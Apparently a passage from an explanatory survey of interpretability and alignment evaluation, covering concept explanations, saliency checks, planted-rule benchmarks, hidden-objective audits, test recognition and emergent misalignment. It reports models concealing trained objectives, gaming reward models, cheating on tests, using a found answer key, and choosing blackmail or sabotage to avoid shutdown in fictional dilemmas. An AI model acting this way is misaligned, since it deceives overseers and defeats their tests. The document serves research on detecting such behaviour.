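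Separating cases can test the concepts as well as the final answer. In the example, a tester could add ink without changing the border and see the border score rise. Rounding the score to 0 or 1 would stop this leak, but would also remove information about how irregular the border is.

### Finding concepts without naming them first

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a list of neurons may not be a good list of concepts. A **sparse autoencoder** looks for better units, again without anyone naming them in advance. It learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and describes each activity a as a sum of a few of them. In a simple version, training minimises

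‖a − Σ f_i d_i‖² + λ Σ f_i,

where f_i is the amount of direction i and cannot be negative. The first term penalises an inaccurate description, and the second penalises a long one. Afterwards, people or another model name each direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The description with the smallest penalty may be the wrong one. Suppose the autoencoder has learned directions for darkness (1, 0), an irregular border (0, 1) and ink (0.6, 0.8). An activity of (3, 4) equals five units of ink, but it also equals three units of darkness plus four of irregular border. The penalty is 5λ for the first description and 7λ for the second. The autoencoder will therefore use the ink direction, even if the picture shows a dark, irregular lesion with no ink.

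By mid-2024, researchers had used sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, but the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still lists several faults. Some directions never activate, and others are duplicates. One broad concept may split into several narrow ones, or a narrow direction may activate in place of the broad one in some cases. Training the autoencoder again with a new seed can also produce different directions. The model may therefore represent ink even if a developer finds no direction for it.

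For language models, some tools translate internal activity into text. The "logit lens" treats activity from a middle layer as if it were the last layer's and shows which words the model would predict from it. Patchscopes use a language model to explain its own intermediate activity, and LatentQA trains a language model to describe such activity. The longer descriptions are easy to read but could come from a guess about the context instead of from the activity. A better check is to change the activity and see whether the description and the model's behaviour change to match, or to use a model with a planted rule. Anthropic already builds monitors on tools of this kind, though in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet dependable enough to be the main safeguard.

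### Different examples, different explanations

Concept explanations also depend on the labelled examples used to produce them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier using two collections of labelled photographs. With the first collection, the top concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard. With the second, they were a plaything and a road. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different names, including one named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other.

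The concept activation vectors also differed. Their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Yet the vectors identified their concepts well within their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. A vector that identifies a concept accurately in one set of pictures may therefore be of little use for another set. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept examples that resemble the model's training data.

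They also question explanations that use concepts harder to learn than the class itself. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising bathtubs, bathtubs should be easier to learn than bathrooms. The researchers scored how well simple classifiers could learn each concept and scene class, where 100% is perfect. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One explanation of "bathroom" (43.3%) used toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) and three other concepts that were even harder. These scores cast doubt on the explanation but do not prove it wrong, because a network might combine several faint signs of a bathroom without detecting any single object reliably.

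Long explanations are hard for people to use. In a study of 125 online workers, participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when they had to check a list of eight, 61.0% with 16 and 56.8% with 32. When offered explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Most people therefore want at most about 32 concepts, but their accuracy is already lower at 16. Even eight concepts helped only slightly. Participants who used them to guess which of four classes the model had chosen were right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for those who saw only example pictures.

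### Explanations that do not reproduce the model

Making an explanation easier to follow can also make it less accurate. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared explanations that record each concept as present or absent with ones that use unrestricted numerical scores. In telling indoor from outdoor scenes, the average distance between the explanations and the model's outputs was 4.20 for the present-or-absent kind and 0.93 for the numerical kind. With 16 types of scene, the distances were 2.95 and 1.26.

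In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026), Kumar and Ahuja tested seven methods that discover concepts automatically. Each method reports how strongly a concept is present and how important it is. Kumar and Ahuja multiplied these two values, added up the products for each class and compared the totals with the model's own scores. They first showed that some earlier measures of faithfulness were unreliable. One gave explanations a perfect mark even after they had replaced the importance values with random numbers.

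The table shows results for a classifier of everyday objects, with five concepts per class. Misplaced probability is the share of the total probability that the explanation assigns to different classes than the model does.

| Method | Same top answer as the model | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 93.2% |
| C-SHAP | 6.3% | 88.2% |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 87.8% |
| ICE | 98.9% | 62.8% |
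| MCD | 99.4% | 42.6% |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 19.5% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. ICE almost always gave the model's top answer but misplaced most of the probability, so an explanation can match the model's answers without being faithful, just as a classifier can give the right answers without having learned the intended concept. The sparse autoencoder did best on this task, but MCD was closer to the model when the task was to predict attributes of faces.

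The test covers only the last layer, so it does not show how well these methods describe earlier layers. It also allows only five concepts per class, but raising that limit did not reliably help. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off, the sparse autoencoder improved and then fluctuated, and the other four methods gained little or got worse on at least one measure.

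## Testing explanation methods on models whose rule is known

Kumar and Ahuja checked whether an explanation reproduces the model's scores, but an explanation can do that and still give the wrong reasons. Testing whether a method recovers the real rule requires knowing that rule, and nobody knows it for an ordinary model. Researchers therefore train a model to follow a rule they chose, confirm that it does, and see whether the explanation method finds the rule. They can also run the method on a sound model and count how often it reports a problem that isn't there.

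### Heat maps of a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used a simpler check that needs no planted rule. They replaced the learned weights in trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. Randomising every layer removes everything the network learned, so if the heat map still looks the same, it was not showing what the trained network had learned.

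Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while passing the gradient back through the network, produced maps that hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using any model. Two other methods, including gradients multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised much of the network, but the scores no longer matched the original ones on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. A person looking at the map could easily have missed this change.

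Later work showed that the check is less reliable than it seemed, because its result can depend on the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing except the digit, so a trained and a random network may both produce maps of the digit. They combined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, into single pictures in which only one of the two determined the label. On these pictures, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the photograph that determined the label for the trained network and both photographs for the random one, so it now passed the check.

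A useless method can also pass the randomisation check. Researchers often compare two heat maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is near 1 for similar pictures and near 0 for unrelated ones. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that random noise gets almost the best possible result, because two noise maps have nothing in common. In a removal test that blurred the highest-ranked regions, similar to Montavon and colleagues', Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients, reversing the 2018 ranking. A map that never changes is still suspicious, but passing the check is little evidence that a method is faithful.

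### Planted tags, stripes and blurs

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in the training data for image classifiers. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures for one class, such as children before puberty.

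They then confirmed that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to pictures that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class. A model counted as sound only if less than 10% of pictures switched for every cue.

The study covered three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept activation vectors (TCAV) and rankings of the most influential training examples. The ideal attribution heat map for a defective model highlights only the cue. The table shows how similar the real maps were to that ideal, measured by SSIM, for pictures with a hospital tag.

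| Method | Bone age: defective model | Bone age: sound model | Dog breeds: defective model | Dog breeds: sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad (averaged gradients) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the sound model's plain gradient map resembled the "only the tag" map slightly more than the defective model's did. Someone who rejected models because of such maps would therefore reject sound ones too. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no clear outline to highlight.

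TCAV gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers tested for each cue by name, it detected the tag and the stripes but had difficulty with the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the results for defective and sound models were too similar to tell apart. For all three cues, the rankings of training examples included more pictures with the cue when the model was defective, but only someone who already suspected the cue would know to look for it.

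The researchers compared heat maps on pictures without the cue, to represent a user who does not know about it. This is a harsh test because held-out pictures usually contain the cue too, as they did when Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag.

The user study provides more direct evidence. The researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants received a warning about possible false cues. The table gives median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

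| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the defective model, although SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered the median answer from 4 to 3, so they seem to have raised some doubt. Only people given both the warning and TCAV rejected the model. People shown the influential examples gave the same lukewarm answer every time.

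### Can a computer see what people miss?

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the 2022 similarity measures are hard to interpret. In a toy example, they found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known cues, while perfect heat maps scored 1.000. They replaced the human user with a second classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a defective or a sound model. The divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

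For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 defective and 100 sound models on pictures of simple shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30 of each kind.

| Shapes and planted cue | Heat maps | Influential examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square in the corner | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
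| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 3D shapes, square in the corner | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

With the 3D shapes, heat maps revealed the defective models almost every time, even on pictures that neither contained the cue nor belonged to the planted class. Cardozo and colleagues themselves could see nothing unusual in those maps.

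This shows that explanations can contain information that people overlook, but not that the information helps with an unknown cue. The second classifier was trained on 70 models with exactly the same cue, each labelled as defective, and a user who had those models would already know what was wrong. A stronger test would train the classifier on models with the stripe and test it on models with the square. The score also identifies a model as defective without showing why. The reply therefore weakens the 2022 measurements but not the finding that people failed to notice a cue they had not been told about.

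### Language models with planted decision trees

A language model can explain itself in words. When an auditor discovers the model's rule using a tool that inspects its internals, the tool may have contributed nothing, because the auditor could have learned as much by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to separate the tool's contribution from what the auditor could learn by asking.

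Researchers fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each request listed ten fields, such as brand, colour and horsepower. Each copy learned its own randomly chosen decision tree, which used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies learned to add a true explanation to each answer, a third learned to give no explanation, and a third learned to explain a different rule that used none of the fields in their tree.

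An auditing program then saw ten requests with the model's answers. In most conditions, it also saw one tool's output on the same ten requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 guessed the rule, and GPT-4.1 applied the guess to 90 further requests to predict the model's decisions. The table shows how often these predictions were correct. The 90% intervals extend about two percentage points on either side.

| What the auditor had besides ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
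|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool for examining their internals. Asking a model that had learned to mislead was slightly worse than not asking. When the models gave no explanation or a false one, the gradient methods added roughly three to five points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, which is meant to reconstruct the internal steps that lead to an answer, gave no reliable benefit.

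The likely reason is that a model has to represent every field to read the request but uses only some of them when deciding. If the model buys only red cars, gradients pick out the colour, whereas a tool that lists what the model represents also finds the brand. Zhong and colleagues checked this using the importance scores that each tool gave to the fields. With the logit lens, the identity of the field explained 47% of the variation in scores, and whether the rule used the field explained only another 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. Scores from sparse autoencoders separated used from unused fields no better than chance.

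Gradients were better at finding the right fields than at recovering the whole rule. For trees with four fields and no explanation, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 34% to 57%, but prediction accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. A tree like that has many thresholds, and ten examples provide little information about them. When only three examples were available, relevance patching raised accuracy by about ten points.

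Part of the gain may be possible without examining the model's internals. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program designed for rules that are decision trees, as this one was known to be. The program generates trees that fit the ten answers and takes a majority vote. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions, close to the gradient methods. Real auditors rarely know the form of the rule, so they could not rely on this method. But the result suggests that GPT-5.1 was not using all the information in the ten answers.

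These are small models with artificial rules. The request always named the relevant fields, whereas a real model may rely on something that nobody would think to list. The auditor also could not choose its own questions. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under these favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed under harder ones, which is reasonable provided the models are normal apart from their planted rules.

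Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the released Pando models and found that fine-tuning had damaged their general abilities. Their chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues then trained models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may be due to how the researchers planted the rules.

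### Searching for a hidden objective

In Pando, the auditor knows which decision to explain. Marks and colleagues set a more open task in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward model used in its training, and to conceal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then had to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded.

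The study's methods included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. Other methods did not look inside the model. One had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things it has learned not to say as an assistant.

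Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that such an audit can work. This result gives only a rough estimate of how often such audits succeed, because all four teams studied the same model and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the audit.

AuditBench replaces the teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained the models not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

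The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that did use the target's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On models with stronger training against confessing, these tools made the agent slightly worse on average.

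Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case, a model that argued against regulating AI. The agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with them, up from one, though two of the outside tools raised that number to 15. In another case, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, but the agent never worked out that the model was cheating by writing in the expected test answers. So a tool can find the right evidence without helping the person or program that interprets it.

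Each of the 56 models has something to find, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty, so these scores measure how often it finds the right answer but not how often it raises a false alarm. False alarms were a problem when the researchers steered models towards honesty by altering their internal activity. The models often reported faults they did not have, the agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

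### How the planting changes the result

Later in 2026, Szablewski and colleagues tested whether such scores depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. They trained 61 small models with three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. Within each family, they used up to seven training recipes and adjusted them until the models showed the habit about equally often. The internal tools still detected the habit far more easily in some models than in others, and the best recipe for one habit was often not the best for another.

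One tool, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on the directly trained models. The researchers then trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, and on these it led to the right answer 16.3% of the time, although the habit was about as strong. Most of the better results also required comparing the model with a copy from before the habit was planted. An auditor who suspects that a fault arose somewhere in ordinary training may have no clean copy.

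In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour in ordinary use instead of planting a rule. In one case, input names misled Gemma 3 27B about the range of a function that produces random numbers. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts when the code named the inputs "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Thousands of edits like this show what a behaviour depends on, so researchers can use the results as the known answer in place of a planted rule.

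An AI predictor then read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes internal activity in words all failed to improve its predictions. The result was the same for two target models and three families of predictor.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning leaves an obvious trace. For example, representations of submarines in a model answering a question about gardening are a sign that something is wrong. In natural cases, by contrast, the cause of an error is usually an ordinary part of the request, such as the word "max". The tools' outputs mentioned both "max" and the error but rarely connected them. The verbal tool stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

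The study left out gradient attribution, the one kind of internal method that helped in Pando, so it does not show that every method fails on natural behaviour. It also covered only cases that an edit to the prompt could explain. When such an edit is possible, the edited prompt serves as a separating case, and testing the model on it requires no internal tool. People most want internal tools for cases that prompt edits cannot explain, such as finding out whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

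### What to ask of a method

Anyone evaluating an explanation method needs both its detection rate, which is the share of models with a planted rule that it exposes, and its false-alarm rate on sound models. Either figure alone is of little use. For example, a method that called every model defective would have a perfect detection rate.

Suppose 10 of 100 models rely on a bad cue, and a method flags 80% of those but also 20% of the other 90. It flags 26 models in total, of which eight rely on the cue.

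| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms | Correct alarms | Bad models among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 26 | 8 (31%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |
| 80% | 5% | 12.5 | 8 (64%) | 2 of 87.5 (2%) |
| 20% | 20% | 20 | 2 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

In the last row the method is useless, because a flagged model is no more likely to be bad than any other. The same method can be in the first row for hospital tags and in the last for blurred backgrounds. The rates also depend on who uses the method. Participants in Adebayo and colleagues' study used TCAV successfully only when they knew what to look for, and the agent in AuditBench had good evidence but failed to use it well.

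The planted rules should therefore resemble the one the user fears. This is fairly easy to arrange for the skin classifier. Developers could train ten copies of their own model on pictures in which ink goes with cancer and ten on pictures in which it does not, then ask a dermatologist who has not heard about the ink to sort the copies using the heat maps. With only ten sound copies, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 26% even if the dermatologist raised none. This figure comes from the same formula as for separating cases.

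Wang and colleagues did something similar with medical language models, planting biases such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. How closely a planted fault resembles a real one is much harder to judge when the fault is a hidden objective in a large language model. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which way of planting a behaviour comes closest to the faults of future models, and they recommend testing each tool on many kinds of planted behaviour.

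## Whether a language model learned the values it was trained on

An ordinary assistant has no planted rule that researchers can use to check their tools. Companies train it to be helpful, honest and harmless. They start with a network that predicts text and adjust it using feedback from evaluators, who may be people or other models. The evaluators can reward only what seems helpful, honest or harmless to them.

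Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless and ethical. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watched a robot claw through a camera and rewarded its control program for grasping a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp.

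Each of the three values has a rival concept of this kind. Leaving aside whose idea of harm should count, these invented cases separate the two:

| Value | Intended concept | What evaluators may reward instead | Separating case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Solving the user's problem | Convincing the user that the solution works | A program that passes the user's quick check and fails a week later |
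| Honest | Saying what the model takes to be true | Saying what the evaluator takes to be true | A question on which the evaluator is mistaken and the model has better information |
| Harmless | Not contributing to harm | Refusing requests that sound harmful | A parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix |

### Honest answers and approved answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) analyses honesty using an imaginary AI weather reporter, which reads a weather station's measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check its answers about temperature against those measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, which the station does not measure. Sunshine is a latent variable for the developers, meaning that it affects the measurements but they do not observe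 it. ELK, the research proposal that Miles challenges, aims to get a model to report what it knows about such variables.

The paper calls an answer truthful if it matches the actual weather, and honest if it gives the value that the model considers most likely. The two can differ, as when a football referee makes an honest mistake by trusting a linesman who is right 99% of the time. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same once a model is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding truthful answers therefore looks like a good way to train honesty, as long as the evaluators know the truth.

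Suppose the evaluators look only at temperature and rainfall, and call every warm, dry day sunny. All the training reports come from an inland station, where that label is always correct. The developers then use the model on the coast, where 20 of every 100 warm, dry days are foggy, and these are exactly the ones without wind. The model also receives the wind speed, and it has learned about coastal fog from other text.

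| Day | Is it sunny? | Evaluators' judgement | Honest model | Model that predicts the evaluators' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland, warm and dry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inland, cold and wet | No | No | No | No |
| Coast, warm, dry and windy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coast, warm, dry and still | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Friedl and colleagues call the model in the last column an evaluation simulator. Both models get full marks on every inland report, so even perfect feedback there does not distinguish them. On the coast's warm, dry days, the honest model is always right and the simulator is right 80% of the time. But the evaluators would approve all of the simulator's answers and only 80% of the honest model's.

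The paper proves a theorem for each stage of this story. A model is "fully capable" here if it earns the highest possible reward however conditions change. If evaluators make mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, as they would if the developers added coastal reports, then every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes are less of a problem, because honest answers still earn the most if evaluators press the wrong button for 5% of answers and nobody can predict which.

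The impossibility theorem applies when evaluators make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Training that does not favor one fully capable model over another may then produce the simulator, so no such training strategy is certain to produce an honest model, however good the feedback was.

Like a mole with ink beside it, a still day on the coast is a separating case, but the people who would normally label it get it wrong. Somebody has to find the answer another way, such as by going to the coast. Developers of a language model can sometimes create a case like this by keeping a fact from the evaluators. For example, they could put a subtle bug in a program, confirm that the evaluators miss it, and see whether the model says the program is correct. This method works only for facts that someone can check.

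### How much the theorem rules out

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that training does not favour some fully capable models over others. Real training is usually biased, for example towards simple solutions. The abstract claims the result for any strategy that relies only on a model's behaviour, but the theorem is narrower, because a procedure that uses only a model's answers could still happen to favour honest models.

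It could also favour simulators, because "warm and dry means sunny" is a simpler rule than anything about coastal fog. But a model that already represents the weather for other purposes may need little extra machinery to report it, whereas predicting the evaluators also requires a model of them. The theorem does not establish which outcome is more likely. Training could produce an honest model 99% of the time or 1% of the time, and in either case the developers could not tell from the inland scores which kind of model they had.

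The theorems also simplify the problem by assuming that the model and the developers share one set of variables, that every question refers clearly to one of them, and that the model is never wrong about what it observes. Without a shared set of variables, the problem would probably be harder, since a model may have nothing that corresponds to the question. No real model is fully capable, so the theorems describe a limit that real systems can only approach.

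The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine the model's internal activity, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using these methods to provide feedback. But they can have the same ambiguity. Suppose researchers use only the inland reports to look for a direction in the model's activity that separates sunny from overcast days. They might find a direction for "it is sunny" or one for "the evaluators would say it is sunny", and either would fit those reports perfectly. They would need the foggy days to tell the two apart. If they then trained the model on that internal signal, the signal would become weaker evidence, as heat maps do after training has penalised the bad ones.

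Some evidence suggests that real models move towards pleasing the grader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour graders' preferences over users' instructions. This finding concerns whose wishes a model follows rather than whether it reports hidden facts, but in both cases the rival to the intended concept is "what the grader would approve".

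### Tests that a model can recognise

Testing a finished model is also harder if its behaviour depends on signs of a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example of an agent that must cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test maps, but in only half the maps in ordinary use. An agent that avoids lava passes every test, and so can an agent that only follows the rails. The rails are a sign of a test even though the second agent has no concept of tests. The paper's result therefore covers fragile models, such as the agent that follows the rails, as well as models that behave well strategically.

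The theorem has three conditions:

- Testers observe behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- A model's behaviour may depend on signs that go with testing.
- Two possible models behave identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

No test of that kind can then show which of the two models the testers have, even if only one is aligned. The proof is short because the last condition already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a limit that holds only under its conditions. The problem resembles the grue puzzle, except that adding a missing case to the test may change the behaviour the developer wanted to see.

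The paper also limits how far behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use:

V ≤ √(2I).

V is the largest possible gap between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in ordinary use. I is the mutual information between what the model can observe and whether it is in a test. This measures how much the observations reveal, here in natural-logarithm units and assuming that tests and ordinary use are equally common. If the signs point the right way equally often in both settings, the formula gives these limits:

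| How often the signs are right | I | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0 | 0 points |
| 60% | 0.020 | 20 points |
| 75% | 0.131 | 51 points |
| 90% | 0.368 | 86 points |

If the signs that distinguish tests from ordinary use are right only 60% of the time, a behaviour that occurs in 1% of tests could still occur in up to 21% of ordinary cases. Making tests more like ordinary use lowers this upper limit. But testers have to estimate how well the model could distinguish tests from ordinary use, and it may detect differences that people miss.

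### What recent models do in tests

Current models often recognise tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects figures published by AI companies. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, 16% of a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations. In about 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a later Claude model wrote that it seemed to be in a test.

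Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that silent recognition is much more common than spoken recognition. Their figures are only suggestive, because they come from different tests. The translation tool may also make mistakes.

A model that recognizes a test can spoil the measurement. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had identified a benchmark from the unusually specific form of some web-research questions, then found and used the answer key. The score no longer measured only how well the model could do research.

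A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, but an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe, suggests that recognition does affect behaviour. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Training against covert actions had reduced them but had also made models more aware of their situation, so part of the reduction may have come from that awareness.

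More recent results from OpenAI point the other way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations correctly less often in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made a large difference, raising success if the description was correct and lowering it if the description was wrong.

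The gap was also widest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test. So test scores can understate good behaviour as well as overstate it. A model's guess about what the tester wants may matter more than whether it notices that it is being tested. Such an effect would fit either a model that tries to please evaluators or a cooperative model that takes a description of the task at face value, and the experiment does not distinguish the two.

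A developer should therefore report results from test-like and realistic settings separately. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that when the two settings are weighted equally, a model that behaves well in every test but never in ordinary use averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time in both. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, because each method has gaps.

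### The same answers can teach different lessons

Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour well beyond that task. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Betley and others in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views. This is called **emergent misalignment**. Training on very similar data without the security flaws did not cause it.

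Fine-tuning can cause misalignment even when the training answers are harmless. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, and these models also gave some misaligned answers on other subjects, while models trained on popular tastes did not. The researchers suspect that the models treated the odd answers as a sign of ill will. A model trained on insecure code could likewise have learned either "write insecure code" or "be malicious", and a test that covers only coding cannot show which.

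Inoculation prompting changes what a model learns from its training answers without changing the answers themselves. Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. Normally, the model then used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects too. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples and removed it after training, the model almost never answered in Spanish, though it still often used capitals. With an instruction about capitals instead, the model rarely used capitals but still often answered in Spanish.

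They did the same with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training. Once they removed the instruction, the models were much less misaligned but still had the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code.

Their explanation is that the instruction makes the answers unsurprising, so training does less to change how the model behaves in general. Two checks support this. In training on insecure code, a similar instruction that did not mention the flaws had no such effect. In the other check, the researchers taught a small model to associate invented personas with particular habits, and an instruction that relied on this association worked only after the model had learned it. The effect therefore depended on what the instruction meant to the model as well as on its wording.

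Inoculation does not fully remove the unwanted trait. Inoculated models could still show broad misalignment when given an instruction such as "You write insecure code", even though that instruction did not appear in training and did not ask for broad misalignment. A test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed this.

### Near-copies of a test and advice about dilemmas

When developers find bad behaviour in a test, they can train the model on similar cases until the score improves. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this teaches a model the right values. The tests placed Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could reach a goal or avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did something like this in 22% of cases.

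| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also explains its values | about 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

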